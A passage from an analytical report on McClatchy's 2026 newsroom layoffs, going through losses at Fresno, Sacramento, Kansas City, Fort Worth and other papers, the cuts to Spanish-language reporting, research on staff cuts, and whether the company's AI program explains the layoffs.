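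Tehee estimated the loss at "maybe around 30-40%" of the newsroom and said roughly a dozen people were left. The two estimates are consistent only at the upper end of that range. If 12 people remained after eight left, the Bee had lost 40 percent of a staff of 20. If those eight had been 30 percent of the newsroom, about 19 people would have remained.

That dozen covers California's fifth-largest city and a county of about a million people. Christopher Kirkpatrick, the Bee's editor, didn't answer Weaver's request for comment on the paper's future, so readers were not told publicly which subjects it would drop.

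One of the seven reporters was Melissa Montalvo, whose reporting on a man's death at Mary's Chicken, a poultry producer in nearby Sanger, prompted a state investigation. NewsGuild-CWA's list of Fresno losses begins with an unnamed accountability reporter, probably Montalvo, who had won the region's top journalism prize two years running.

The poultry story shows a limit of Farmer's rule that spending should follow subscriber interest. If a state investigation makes a plant safer, the people who work there benefit whether or not they have ever bought the paper. McClatchy earns no revenue from that benefit, so letting the reporter go may be a sound commercial decision. But even if McClatchy could show that subscribers had little interest in this kind of reporting, that would be a poor measure of what Fresno lost.

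Tehee thought other news organizations would not replace the lost positions. Fresnoland and GV Wire both report on local government, whereas in Bradenton, according to the union, nobody else offered the same coverage. But they would have to find money for more reporters, and eight jobs are a lot for small newsrooms to replace.

### The Sacramento Bee and the smaller California papers

The Sacramento Bee lost staff. The union and Noveck name it among the affected papers, and Walters (2026), in *Sacramento Bee slashes staff as Gov. Gavin Newsom weighs state aid*, describes the cuts as deep. Walters wrote a political column for the Bee for 33 years before moving it to CalMatters, a nonprofit site that competes with the paper in covering state government. Most of the piece is a history of Sacramento's newspapers, and it doesn't include how many jobs were cut or which ones.

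Tofel, the former news executive, estimated that McClatchy cut at least 18 newsroom jobs in California. If this includes all eight people in Fresno, the company cut at least ten jobs elsewhere in the state, or at least 11 if Tofel left out the Fresno editor. Sacramento probably accounts for most of those, since it is by far the largest of the other California papers.

The Bee's guild had 35 members in March. Laying off ten of them would be a 29 percent cut, close to the lower of the two figures for guild members across the chain. Ten is only an illustration, because "18 or more" has no upper limit and some of the other jobs were probably at smaller papers. It suggests that the Bee could have had a heavy cut and still fared better than Fresno or Boise.

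At least one investigative reporter, Ariane Lange, stayed at the Bee. Lange, the union vice chair, had documented the city's traffic deaths. She was still working at the paper a week after the layoffs, when Columbia Journalism Review published its article, and in October, when Mills Rodrigo wrote.

The larger uncertainty is whether the layoffs reached the reporters who cover the state Capitol. Walters recalls that almost every California daily once had at least one reporter there, watching local legislators and bills with local effects. Only a handful of newspaper reporters still cover the Capitol, some of them at The Sacramento Bee. Losing them would also affect readers in Fresno and Modesto, where McClatchy's papers depend on the Sacramento newsroom for much of their state news. If McClatchy cut local reporters instead, the damage would be mostly within Sacramento. The difference matters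 because California was about to elect a new governor, who would take office in January.

The Tribune in San Luis Obispo is the only one of the smaller California papers reported to have had heavy cuts. Velie's article on the layoffs, published in that city, described the paper's newsroom as gutted. The number of jobs cut and the roles involved are unclear. Some of the roughly ten California jobs lost outside Fresno were presumably at The Tribune, which would reduce Sacramento's share.

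It is also unclear whether McClatchy laid off anyone at The Modesto Bee or the Merced Sun-Star. Noveck's story doesn't mention either paper, but it names only some of the places affected.

### The Kansas City Star

The Kansas City Star lost seven journalists. Mike Hendricks, a former Star reporter who helped start the paper's union, wrote in a post about the day's events that seven reporters and writers were losing their jobs and that all but one belonged to the union. Tony's Kansas City, a blog openly hostile to the Star, quoted his post in *TKC Told You So* (2026). Almost three weeks later, the public radio station KCUR also reported seven, in Ujiyediin's *Kansas City Star layoffs left the region with even less government accountability* (2026). These counts are consistent with the union's statement that it lost six members, which appeared on a fundraising page quoted in Tony's Kansas City's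 *Kansas City Star GoFundMe Begs For Donations After Layoffs* (2026).

According to the fundraising page, the Star lost its "team of government accountability reporters," who covered Kansas City and its suburbs in both Missouri and Kansas. Hendricks, citing several sources, said it lost most of its local government and watchdog reporters. Both may be right, since the Star could have eliminated the team while keeping a reporter elsewhere in the newsroom who sometimes writes about government. Neither account gives the number of the seven who belonged to the team, or the number of journalists the paper still has.

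These reporters had covered routine city hall news and the negotiations over new stadiums for the Royals, the city's baseball team, and the Chiefs, its football team. The stadium story shows why a Kansas City paper needs reporters who work in both states. In December 2025 the Chiefs agreed to leave Missouri for a new stadium in Kansas, with bonds repaid from sales taxes covering much of the cost. A reporter who follows only Missouri could cover the loss of the team. The paper also needs someone to examine what Kansas taxpayers are giving up, how the state estimated future sales taxes and what happens if they fall short at any time before the bonds are repaid.

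The reporters had also covered the FIFA World Cup, which Kansas City helped host that summer. The tournament ended on July 19, less than two months before the layoffs. The stadiums and the ordinary business of dozens of suburban governments still needed coverage, but a manager could argue that part of the reporters' workload had ended and that the Star had kept its staff through the period when it needed them most.

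Hendricks called it the Star's biggest layoff in years. He said the union contract guaranteed severance, but many of the seven were fairly new and might get only about four weeks' pay. Few other details are available about what laid-off employees received.

Length of service doesn't explain the cuts across the chain. Recent hires are often laid off first because their severance is usually lower and many union contracts protect senior employees, and Charlotte's two investigative reporters had been at their paper for less than a year. But McClatchy also dismissed the environment reporter at The State after 31 years, a photojournalist in Bradenton after 27 and the sports reporter in Washington after decades. The kind of work seems to have mattered more in those cases, or else managers at each paper made their own choices.

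The new hires in Kansas City lend some support to Farmer's account of the previous five years. The Star had evidently filled some vacancies, which a paper simply letting its local government staff shrink would not have done. The hires also mean that, as in Charlotte, the company cut some reporters before they had much time to build the sources that make a government beat productive.

### Fort Worth Star-Telegram

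NewsGuild-CWA describes four reporting jobs lost at the Fort Worth Star-Telegram in Texas. Noveck confirms that the paper had layoffs but doesn't say which roles were cut, so the union is the only source for those details. The union gives the four jobs as examples, so there may have been more, and it doesn't say how many people remained.

A suburban reporter covered proposals for data centers around Dallas and Fort Worth. Small cities and counties make many of the important decisions about such projects, and their officials may have to judge a developer's request for a tax break or a large supply of water without having handled anything like it before. Residents of one suburb can learn from what happened in the next only if someone is following both, which a reporter assigned to the suburbs as a group is well placed to do.

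Another of the four was a local news reporter, described by the union as a jack of all trades, who covered everything from school board meetings and wheat farmers to government contracts worth billions of dollars. When a paper cuts a generalist, it loses the person it would have sent to important stories outside everyone else's beat, even if no single subject disappears from its coverage.

The paper also lost a service journalism reporter, who answered readers' practical questions on subjects such as new state laws and surveillance technology. Farmer wanted to pay for work that is "difficult to replicate," and of all the jobs McClatchy is known to have cut, this one may fit that reasoning best, because much service journalism is fairly easy to copy once someone has published it. A reader who wants to know what a new Texas law requires can now ask a chatbot or read the summary at the top of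 a Google search, and may never visit the newspaper. But someone still has to find the answer first. If the question is how the Fort Worth police use a particular camera system, a reporter may have to request records or call the department.

The fourth job belonged to a digital sports reporter who had covered events such as the World Cup and the World Series. National outlets cover both in great detail, so this cut also fits the company's stated rule reasonably well. The rule explains the loss of the suburban reporter less well, unless managers thought The Dallas Morning News or the nonprofit Fort Worth Report would cover the same beat.

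### Wichita and Belleville

McClatchy's other midwestern dailies include The Wichita Eagle in Kansas and the Belleville News-Democrat in Illinois, across the Mississippi from St. Louis. It is unclear whether either lost staff on September 10. Noveck does not name them in the story, and does not name Modesto or Merced either.

The union's total of 17 publications is weak evidence that it had no layoffs to report among its members in Wichita, Belleville, Modesto or Merced. Reports of the layoffs name 13 papers outside Washington State, counting El Nuevo Herald separately from the Miami Herald and leaving out The Tribune in San Luis Obispo. The four Washington papers bring the number to 17. But the match could easily be a coincidence. The union may count the two Miami papers as one, The Olympian may have lost nobody, and the total would not include dismissals at papers without a guild.

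## What happened to local coverage

A list of lost jobs shows which subjects McClatchy stopped paying someone to cover, but not what coverage readers lost. A paper can lay off its city hall reporter and still cover the council's biggest votes, or keep a reporter on the beat who is too busy to cover much of it. Identifying what changed would require comparing what the papers published before and after the cuts. Very little work of that sort has appeared, so research on how earlier staff cuts changed coverage is the best guide to the likely effect.

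### The beats that lost reporters

The table groups the known losses by kind of work. Most of the entries come from NewsGuild-CWA, whose lists give examples and aren't complete.

| Kind of coverage | Papers that lost someone | Who remained |
|---|---|---|
| City and county government | Miami, Bradenton, Lexington, Kansas City, State College, Tacoma | No dedicated reporter in Miami, Bradenton or Tacoma; two in Lexington for city and state together |
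| Schools | Charlotte, State College, Tacoma | No dedicated reporter in Tacoma; unclear elsewhere |
| Investigations | Charlotte, Fresno, Tacoma | No investigative reporter in Charlotte; unclear elsewhere |
| Photography and video | Miami, Bradenton, Charlotte, Columbia, Lexington | No photographer in Bradenton, no video producer in Miami; unclear elsewhere |
| Sports | Miami, Fort Worth, Lexington, Tacoma | One person for student athletes in Tacoma; unclear elsewhere |

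The layoffs most often cut local government coverage. Jon Schleuss, the NewsGuild's president, told Mills Rodrigo that many of the people McClatchy chose to lay off were accountability journalists. But local papers probably have more reporters covering government and schools than most other subjects, so any large round of layoffs would include many of them.

The Centre Daily Times shows how hard it is to infer a motive from such a list. It had five news reporters and one sports reporter, and all three of the people it lost covered news. If managers had chosen three of the six at random, they would have spared the sports reporter half the time, so the pattern is weak evidence of a deliberate choice. Showing that McClatchy targeted accountability reporting would require full staff lists from many more papers.

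Counting beats can also understate a loss, because reporters in small newsrooms cover several subjects. The union's list mentions one lost "environmental watchdog" near the Canadian border. Fletcher (2026), in *Bellingham Herald newsroom staff cut by a third*, reports that the Herald laid off Rachel Showalter, who covered housing and homelessness and also worked as an editor, and Jack Belcher, who covered transportation, the environment and breaking news. One editor and four reporters remained. The two layoffs would bring the known losses in Washington State to eight, one more than the union counted. The union may have left out Showalter because she was also an editor.

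Some of these beats had been shrinking for years. In the Knight family's era, the Miami Herald covered government meetings in detail, even in small cities, according to Miami Today. Long before the September layoffs, the Herald had one local government reporter covering both North Miami and Coral Gables, which are at opposite ends of the metropolitan area. When that reporter left, the paper filled neither beat and moved toward having one person monitor the county's 30 smallest towns and cities, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The Herald therefore lost one of its main remaining local government beats when it lost its City Hall reporter in 2026.

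### Spanish-language reporting

McClatchy laid off all the writers at El Nuevo Herald in Miami, the last reporter at Vida en el Valle in Fresno and the only Spanish-speaking reporter at the Tri-City Herald in Washington State. Latinos are the majority or the second-largest group in each area. *McClatchy layoffs hurt Spanish-language reporting across the U.S* (Salanga, 2026), published by The Objective, a news site about journalism, reported all three losses based on information from the union. Noveck's account of the Miami cuts, which relied on an anonymous source, also reported the loss of El Nuevo Herald's writers.

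The Miami Herald started a Spanish-language supplement in 1976, after Cuban exiles had been settling in the city for more than 15 years. It relaunched the supplement as El Nuevo Herald in 1987 and made it a separate paper in 1998. Miami-Dade County now has about 2.7 million people, roughly two-thirds of whom speak Spanish at home. The county has large Cuban, Venezuelan, Nicaraguan and Colombian communities, for whom an election or a crackdown in another country can be local news.

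El Nuevo Herald could continue without writers by running translations of Miami Herald stories, but McClatchy has not announced what it will do. Translations would give Spanish speakers only the news that the Miami Herald had found, and the Miami Herald no longer has a City Hall reporter. A Venezuelan family with a story about an immigration arrest might also be less likely to call a newsroom that had laid off the reporters they read.

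Readers who relied on El Nuevo Herald can still get news in Spanish from Miami's Univision and Telemundo stations and from the newspaper Diario Las Américas, though one fewer group of reporters is competing to find stories. Diario Las Américas, founded in 1953, reported the Herald's layoffs in Graterol's *Despidos masivos en McClatchy*.

Fresno has fewer alternatives. Vida en el Valle has published in Spanish and English since 1990, and Salanga describes it as Central California's longest-running bilingual newspaper. Its founder, Juan Esparza Loera, told Salanga, "I'm heartbroken." The paper serves the San Joaquin Valley, a farming region where about half the population is Latino. Publishing in both languages suits families in which the grandparents read Spanish and the children read English.

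Vida en el Valle was a free paper that depended on advertising, so the rule in Greg Farmer's memo that spending should follow subscriber interest suited it poorly. Its readers could have valued it highly without appearing in McClatchy's subscription figures. The fair commercial measure would be what advertisers paid to reach those readers, and the company has published nothing about that.

The Tri-City Herald is an English-language daily that has covered Kennewick, Pasco and Richland since 1947. More than half of Pasco's residents are Hispanic, and many work in orchards, vineyards and food-processing plants. The paper's loss affects whom it can interview as well as what it can publish. In February 2015, Pasco police shot and killed Antonio Zambrano-Montes, an orchard worker from Mexico who had been throwing rocks. Protests followed. A reporter who spoke only English could have covered the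 press conferences but would have needed an interpreter to interview many of the people who knew him.

Other chains have made similar cuts. Alden Global Capital, the hedge fund that lost the 2020 auction for McClatchy, quietly ended the San Diego Union-Tribune's Spanish-language weekly, according to KPBS's *How the demise of The Union-Tribune’s Spanish-language edition impacts San Diego Latinos* (2024). Hiram Soto, a former columnist there, said that offering information in both languages was especially important in an election year. His point also applies to McClatchy, which dismissed its Spanish-language writers less than eight weeks before the midterm elections.

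### Coverage since September

Belcher in Bellingham and the laid-off Idaho Statesman staff stayed on the payroll until October 11, so some of the layoffs' effect on coverage could not appear until mid-October. By early December, their papers had published without them for less than eight weeks.

Tacoma's $40 million budget deficit was a major local government story during that time. On October 6, the Seattle television station Fox 13 reported proposals to cut up to 100 municipal jobs, end public safety programs and raise business fees (Janavel, 2026, *Tacoma, WA considers job cuts, taxes to address $40M budget deficit*). Six weeks later, the public radio station KNKX reported that the council had cut more than 100 positions, about half of them already vacant because of a hiring freeze (Sanford, 2026, *Tacoma City Council cuts more than 100 positions to address budget deficit*).

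People in Tacoma could therefore learn the main facts from other outlets. Neither report shows whether The News Tribune also covered the budget, perhaps with a reporter from another beat. Outsiders can easily notice a deficit this large, but a Seattle television station is much less likely to cover a rezoning or a contract for police cameras. A city hall reporter also does much of the useful work on a budget between the proposal and the vote, finding out which programs each department has offered to give up and who is persuading the council to spare them.

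The best-known change in Miami coverage concerned the Herald itself. Lewis criticized the paper for still not having reported its own layoffs almost three weeks after they happened. Lewis competes with the Herald as the founder, editor and publisher of Miami Today, a weekly that Florida Bulldog (2024) described as a respected source of local business and government news. Lewis's column overstated the number dismissed, because its figure of 32 included the frozen positions.

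The criticism was still reasonable. McClatchy had justified the cuts by citing what subscribers wanted, and the Herald's subscribers had an interest in knowing what they would no longer get. The paper had also covered its owner before, in a long 2020 article on Chatham by a Sacramento Bee reporter. But newspapers are often reluctant to cover their own layoffs, so the Herald's silence about them is weak evidence of how well it was covering other news.

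Other outlets made up for the gap in local coverage. On September 14, the public radio station WLRN republished Noveck's Associated Press (AP) account as *More than 30 journalist jobs eliminated at Miami Herald, El Nuevo Herald* (2026). The Herald probably couldn't have republished it, since McClatchy had announced in 2024 that it would stop using the AP.

Miami Today was also reporting on local government. On the day of Lewis's column, it published stories about the caseload of Miami's first inspector general, Miami-Dade County's $750 million lawsuit over an incinerator fire, and a 12-story building in the Allapattah neighborhood. A city hall reporter at the Herald might have covered any of these. But Miami Today had specialized in this kind of news for decades, so its stories were not a response to the layoffs. As a weekly, it also can't follow every development as quickly as a daily can.

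On September 27, the newsletter Court Watch responded directly to the layoffs in Beck's *The Rabbit Hole* (2026), an edition devoted to court stories it expected McClatchy's papers to miss. The editor's note described what reporters gain from years in the same courtrooms, including the ability to notice when a prosecutor brings in a larger coffee than usual. A newsletter's staff can read court filings from anywhere in the country, but they can't get to know courtrooms that well in 17 places at once.

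Bradenton's outlook for local coverage worsened when the Tampa Bay Times, a larger daily nearby, laid off six journalists on December 1, less than a month after major changes in its leadership. They had covered subjects including sports, education and politics (Roa, 2026, *Tampa Bay Times lays off six journalists covering sports, education, politics*). The Times now looks less likely to take on more of Manatee County's news.

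None of these outlets is known to have hired a reporter to take over a beat McClatchy dropped. There is no good public record of which elections or council meetings McClatchy's papers missed that fall. Bryan Clark, the laid-off Idaho Statesman columnist, told Columbia Journalism Review in September that the layoffs would have a "crippling impact" on the information available in Boise. Clark knew the newsroom well but had just lost a job there, and the comment was a prediction. A list of the state and local races the Statesman covered in 2022 and 2026 would be better evidence.

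### Research on staff cuts

In *Paper Cuts* (2021), the political scientist Erik Peterson followed American newspapers over time and compared each paper's political coverage in years when it had more journalists and years when it had fewer. This is better than comparing different papers, because a paper in a state capital will probably publish more politics than one in a beach town regardless of staffing. Staff cuts reduced political coverage at the average newspaper by roughly 300 to 500 stories a year.

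The number doesn't apply directly to the McClatchy papers, because the staff cuts in Peterson's study accumulated over years and a small newsroom like Bradenton's has much less coverage to lose. The method also can't rule out every other explanation. For example, a paper may cut both reporters and political stories because its readers have lost interest in politics. But the result makes it hard to believe that the remaining reporters usually absorb the work of those who leave.

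In *Political Consequences of the Endangered Local Watchdog* (2020), Meghan Rubado and Jay Jennings matched 11 California newspapers with the cities each one covered and examined those cities' mayoral elections. Races were less competitive in cities whose papers had lost staff more sharply, and there was weaker evidence that turnout was lower. One plausible reason is that a mayor's mistakes attract challengers only if somebody reports them. Eleven newspapers are a small sample, and cities with struggling papers may have other problems that discourage candidates.

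Ownership may matter too. In *Local Journalism under Private Equity Ownership* (2022), Michael Ewens, Arpit Gupta and Sabrina Howell found that newspapers bought by private equity firms then employed fewer reporters and editors and shifted their content away from local government. The newspapers also gained digital circulation and were less likely to close. The comparison isn't exact, because Chatham is a hedge fund that took McClatchy over in a bankruptcy. Still, the findings give some support to both sides of the dispute over the September layoffs, because cuts can damage coverage of local government and still help a newspaper survive.

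The best-known annual survey of the industry, by Northwestern University's journalism school, Medill, counts news deserts instead. Medill Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) found 238 such counties, 26 more than the year before, an increase of about 12 percent and the largest in at least five years. Nearly three newspapers closed each week, and most of the new news deserts were in the Midwest. Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) describes a 130-mile stretch of southern Illinois that closures left with essentially no local journalism.

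The McClatchy layoffs did not add to that total. Medill counts a county only when it loses its last source of local news, and a newspaper that lays off half its reporters still counts as a source. The survey therefore can't measure what happened to coverage in Boise or State College.

The 2026 edition of the Medill Local News Initiative's *The State of Local News* identified 287 local news startups from 2022 to 2026. But the 2025 edition found that digital news sites fell far short of replacing the newspapers and jobs lost, and were almost all in metropolitan areas. On that evidence, Charlotte and Miami have a better chance of getting new coverage than rural Centre County, Pennsylvania.

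A count of journalists would show the September layoffs more directly. Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (2026), produced with the media software company Muck Rack, rates 70 percent of American counties as severely undercovered. But this kind of index can't show whether a county lost its restaurant critic or its only city hall reporter.

The same organization estimates that the shortage of local news adds $1.1 billion a year to local governments' borrowing costs, reasoning that lenders want more interest when fewer people check how officials spend money. *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy, 2020) found that municipal borrowing costs rose by 5 to 11 hundredths of a percentage point after newspapers closed. On $100 million of debt, that is $50,000 to $110,000 a year, and the upper end would cover a reporter's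 salary. But McClatchy's papers stayed open, and it is unclear how much borrowing costs rise when a paper loses only some of its reporters.

### The promise of more distinctive reporting

In the internal email that Mills Rodrigo quotes, Farmer wrote that McClatchy remained "deeply committed to local journalism" and promised work strengthened by "sources, investigation, verification, context and judgement." With fewer reporters, doing more of that work would normally mean publishing fewer routine stories.

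There is a sensible case for publishing fewer stories. Papers run many articles that few people read and that other outlets also have, and a reporter who skips five of them might have time for one good investigation. The French newspaper Le Monde cut its output by about a quarter over roughly two years in the late 2010s, and its readership grew. But it was adding journalists at the time, so its experience is better evidence for dropping weak stories than for dropping reporters.

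But in March, Eric Nelson had asked staff for more stories, not fewer. The two aims are compatible if reporters write less and the content scaling agent produces more versions of each article. Readers might then see more articles on the website but fewer new facts.

Research on subscribers also gives reason for caution. In 2019, Medill researchers analyzed reader data from the Chicago Tribune, the San Francisco Chronicle and The Indianapolis Star, and found that how regularly subscribers came back was a better predictor of whether they stayed than how many articles they read. A paper that replaces daily news with an occasional investigation may give people fewer reasons to read it each morning. Farmer could answer that routine reports on zoning meetings never got anyone into the habit of reading the paper, and the study doesn't settle that.

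The promise also depends on which reporters stayed. Investigations often start with something odd that a beat reporter noticed. If McClatchy keeps its best investigative reporters but has nobody at city hall, those reporters will have to find more of their own leads.

### Counting stories before and after

The main accounts of the layoffs don't cite story counts, which could show whether the papers kept covering the subjects whose reporters they lost. Mills Rodrigo mentions an analysis of the Miami Herald and The Kansas City Star, but it measured the share of AI-generated articles.

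A count of local stories before and after the layoffs would have to exclude AI versions, stories from other papers in the chain and articles based only on a press release. Otherwise, it could hide a decline in original reporting. For example, if a paper published 90 original stories and 10 AI versions in a month before the layoffs, then 60 and 50 in a month afterwards (the numbers are invented), its total would rise from 100 to 110 while its original reporting fell by a third. Bylines wouldn't be enough to sort the stories, because some reporters withheld their names and some papers put reporters' ordinary bylines on reworked AI drafts.

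A researcher should start after October 11 and compare the same months in different years, since legislatures and school boards are busier at some times of year than at others. Fall 2025 had no midterm elections, so it would be a poor match for fall 2026 on political news. Fall 2022 would be a better match, but staff losses between then and these layoffs could explain some of the difference.

Measuring how the layoffs affected coverage would also require counting stories at papers that lost few or no reporters. If stories about city government fell by 50 percent in Tacoma and by 20 percent at similar papers without cuts, the layoffs would more plausibly explain the 30-point difference than the whole drop. McClatchy's other papers would be convenient for comparison because they share a website design and company policies, but nobody outside the company knows which non-union papers had layoffs.

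Even in an accurate total, a two-paragraph notice of a tax vote and a month's investigation of the tax would each count as one story. It would be more informative to go through the public calendar of council and school board meetings and check how many led to a story, whether it ran before or after the vote, and whether the reporter interviewed anyone besides officials. If a paper covered half as many meetings but published more stories based on records and interviews, Farmer would have some evidence for management's promise.

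A researcher could do most of this without McClatchy's cooperation, because the meeting calendars are public and the articles are online. Classifying several thousand stories by hand would be slow, though, and the count would miss any the papers had since deleted.

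## Whether AI explains the layoffs

McClatchy's AI program was an obvious possible cause of the layoffs from the first day. Patton pointed out on September 10 that the layoffs came only months after the company's push into AI and the staff revolt over the content scaling agent (CSA). Suspicion about AI's role grew in November, when executives presented a plan to run the whole company on AI.

The claim that AI caused the layoffs can mean that software took over the work of the people who left, that McClatchy moved money from reporters to AI projects, or that AI search services drew visitors, and some revenue, away from the papers. Each explanation needs different evidence. McClatchy's chief executive has argued for the one about search.

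### What executives presented on November 6

The company held the virtual town hall off the record, but Keierleber obtained the audio and a photograph of a slide. Executives told staff that paid digital subscribers had fallen 17 percent in a year. Unique visitors, the number of separate people or devices that visit a site, had fallen 39 percent.

Jeff Dorsey, the chief operating officer, then described Project Catalyst, a restructuring meant to turn the company around. Employees' daily work would incorporate AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. The company would also automate "non-core as well as core functions," drop activities that had lost their value, and raise cash to keep the business running.

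The phrase most relevant to the layoffs, "core functions," is vague. At a newspaper it could mean reporting and editing, or billing and selling advertisements. Most of the known examples are business tasks. McClatchy runs about a dozen AI tools, including ones that identify subscribers who may cancel, forecast revenue and find potential advertisers, according to *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). An AI system drafted that piece, a summary of Keierleber's article, and Abu-Fadel edited it. The tool closest to journalism repackages stories that people have already written.

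Executives also presented four new websites: Crime Hunter, Saltwater South, Camp & Country (about the outdoors) and Student Section (about college sports). The sites feature AI-generated articles and sponsored content, and they rely on Trend Hunter, a company McClatchy bought in 2024 that uses AI to spot consumer trends and sells products such as a $249 red light cap for regrowing hair. Kristine Sherred, the union chair in Washington State, said staff concluded from the meeting that "it wasn't about news."

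The presentation is only indirect evidence about the September layoffs, because Dorsey was describing what the restructuring would do. Some of the plan existed before the layoffs, since McClatchy was advertising for a Saltwater South influencer in August. Executives may well have had the rest in mind when they chose which jobs to cut, but no public document or recording shows that they did.

### The claim that AI took over the work

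The union came closest to claiming that AI explains the layoffs. In a statement quoted by the Labor Heritage Foundation, the NewsGuild said McClatchy should spend as much time working out how to use skilled employees "as it does replacing their work with AI." The statement included no example of a laid-off journalist whose job AI now does. Some union leaders had feared since the December 2025 contract call that McClatchy planned to replace employees' work with AI, Korach reported that winter.

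The most concrete evidence is an estimate that Keierleber published at Straight Arrow, where he worked before the Nieman Lab article. According to Mills Rodrigo, the estimate was that AI-generated content made up as much as 20 percent of the articles at the Miami Herald and The Kansas City Star. The figures came from Originality.ai, whose software estimates from a text's wording whether a language model wrote it.

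The period was probably June to August 2026. *Here's How Kansas City Star Slowly Transitions Into AI Slop* (Tony's Kansas City, 2026) quoted a newsletter in which Dan Margolies, a journalist and former Star employee, gave those months for the Star and put its share at up to 12 percent. If Margolies was citing the same analysis, the 20 percent figure must be the Herald's.

Keierleber cautioned that this kind of software is imprecise. It may flag a formulaic article that a person wrote, or miss an AI draft that an editor has reworked. Both percentages are also upper estimates. A researcher could check the Herald's result fairly easily by counting articles with the AI disclaimer that the paper attaches to its CSA stories. The accuracy of a count at the Star would depend on how consistently the paper labels its CSA stories.

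Some use of AI is normal in the industry. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, a University of Maryland study, used a different detector, Pangram, to check 186,000 articles from 1,500 newspaper brands between June and September 2025. It found that about 9 percent of new articles were at least partly AI-generated, with 5.24 percent classed as AI-generated and 3.98 percent as a mixture of human and AI writing, according to Tobitt (2025), in *Study claims 9% of US newspaper articles at least partly AI generated*. The Star's 12 percent isn't far above that baseline, particularly as newspapers had another year to adopt the technology. The Herald's figure is about twice the baseline, which suggests unusually heavy use even if the detector overcounted somewhat.

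The estimate's dates matter more than the exact share, because everyone who lost a job in September was still employed from June to August, and the AI articles were appearing alongside their work. The estimate shows that McClatchy could publish AI text on a large scale before the layoffs. A second estimate for the months since October, especially one that sorted articles by subject, would be much better evidence of whether AI replaced the journalists.

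The CSA rewrites reporters' finished stories, so a paper with fewer reporters gives it less material, which on its own would be a reason to keep them. But a manager who mainly wants a certain number of pages to sell advertising on could fill the gap with more AI versions of the remaining stories. McClatchy had asked for more stories in March, so managers had an incentive to do this, but no known document connects that incentive to the choice of which jobs to cut in September.

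The CSA is poorly suited to most of the jobs McClatchy cut. It can't photograph a storm, question a council member about a contract that went to a friend, or notice a missing hour in a police report. Tacoma's city hall beat was left empty, and no AI tool is known to cover it. A few jobs were more exposed to AI. Miami's audience team probably spent part of its time writing newsletters and social media posts, which a language model can draft, and AI-translated articles could fill some of the space left by El Nuevo Herald's writers. McClatchy hasn't announced plans to use AI for either.

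One job at the Herald moved away from AI work. In 2025 the paper hired an "AI-Assisted Reporter" to oversee articles produced by AI. An anonymous employee told Mills Rodrigo in July 2026 that this person was now just reporting on real estate.

The replacement claim fits an earlier cut better. In November 2025, McClatchy abolished its real-time desk, which specialized in quick articles. The CSA also produced quick articles as it spread through the newsrooms over the following months. This sequence is only suggestive, because managers might have closed the desk to save money without planning to replace it.

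### The claim that money moved from reporters to AI

A company can favor AI in its budget without using it to do the work of the reporters it dismisses. Mills Rodrigo makes this argument most directly, writing that McClatchy's choice to invest in AI instead of reporters and editors set these layoffs apart. Ariane Lange of The Sacramento Bee told Columbia Journalism Review that the company had made "huge investments" in AI products. Lange also told Mills Rodrigo that dropping Miami's city hall reporter was hard to see as anything but a move away from journalism. Lange's complaint is about what McClatchy wants to publish, and it could be right even if the company never uses AI to cover Miami's city hall.

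McClatchy's hiring supports this claim. According to Margolies, the company announced that it had hired three editors for a new AI-powered Content Innovation Lab days after laying off the Star's local reporters. Patrick Stiegman, a former digital executive at ESPN, will run the lab, which makes content for the new projects. So the company was willing to add editorial staff in September, but for a different kind of work. The two influencer jobs it had advertised in August are further evidence of this.

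The lab's known staff may cost only as much as six or seven reporters, though, and McClatchy laid off at least 100 people. This estimate assumes that Stiegman and the three editors cost $150,000 each a year and a reporter costs $90,000, and both figures are guesses. Having a language model rewrite a news story usually costs a few cents. A transfer of money could therefore explain most of the cuts only if McClatchy also spent heavily elsewhere, such as on Trend Hunter, software contracts or engineers. McClatchy bought Trend Hunter two years before the layoffs, so the purchase can't have used up the 2026 newsroom budget directly, although running and expanding the business might have.

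McClatchy hasn't published what it spends on AI, so outsiders can't tell whether Lange's "huge" means $2 million a year or $30 million. A budget showing newsroom savings assigned to Project Catalyst would settle whether AI explains the layoffs.

Some of the savings may have gone to lenders. Joe Settineri, the chief financial officer, told the November meeting that debt payments already took much of the company's profit, Abu-Fadel reports. He compared the debt to a home loan, where a borrower who doesn't pay it down loses the house. Such debt gives a company a strong reason to cut staff whether or not it is also buying AI. Both explanations can be true, since Dorsey presented AI as a way to raise cash, but critics of the AI spending have mostly not mentioned the debt.

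Revenue was also falling. Executives told staff at an earlier virtual town hall that it was down $34 million from the year before, according to What's New in Publishing. Tony's Kansas City's *Kansas City Star Bosses Demand More AI* (2026) quoted an account in early June that places the meeting in May. At the guessed cost of $90,000 a person, laying off 100 people would save $9 million a year, about a quarter of that drop. McClatchy would have had a reason to make cuts of this size even if it had spent nothing on AI.

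But the drop in revenue doesn't explain why the cuts fell where they did. A company that has lost $34 million in revenue can cut spending on executives, technology, acquisitions or reporters. Executives decided to protect and expand the AI projects while cutting newsrooms. This is a narrower version of Mills Rodrigo and Lange's argument, and the available evidence supports it quite well.

### The claim that AI search cut traffic and revenue

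Tony Hunter, the chief executive, is the main source for this claim. At the May town hall, he attributed half of a 40 percent drop in web traffic to people turning to AI answer services and the other half to the AI summaries in Google's results. Readers who get their answer from a summary have no need to click on the article, so the paper shows fewer advertisements and has fewer chances to sell a subscription.

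Other company figures suggest that the loss of visitors was real and large. Executives said in May that the sites were attracting fewer than 4 million new known users a month, down more than 70 percent from 15 million a year earlier. Publishers generally use "known" for readers they can identify, for example by an email address. The number of new known users fell much more steeply than traffic, so a change in how the company signed people up may have contributed. The 39 percent drop in unique visitors reported in November is close to Hunter's figure.

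Hunter's division of the blame is less convincing. It splits the entire 40 percent loss into two losses of 20 points and attributes none of it to McClatchy's own decisions. But the company closed its Washington bureau and its real-time desk in November 2025. That was within the year covered by the November 2026 figure, and perhaps partly within the one Hunter described in May. The real-time desk existed largely to attract visitors, so the sites must have lost some when it closed. Hunter introduced the estimate for AI summaries with "I believe," and the recording as reported contains no supporting analysis.

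Hunter also has an interest in blaming Google. In January, McClatchy filed a federal antitrust lawsuit accusing Google's parent company, Alphabet, of rigging the online advertising market, Straight Arrow reported. Hunter told staff that Google had forced the papers into its AI summaries by threatening to drop them from search. Before Straight Arrow's story appeared, Google had said that its AI features were meant to give a useful overview while prominently showing relevant links. It didn't respond to questions about the lawsuit.

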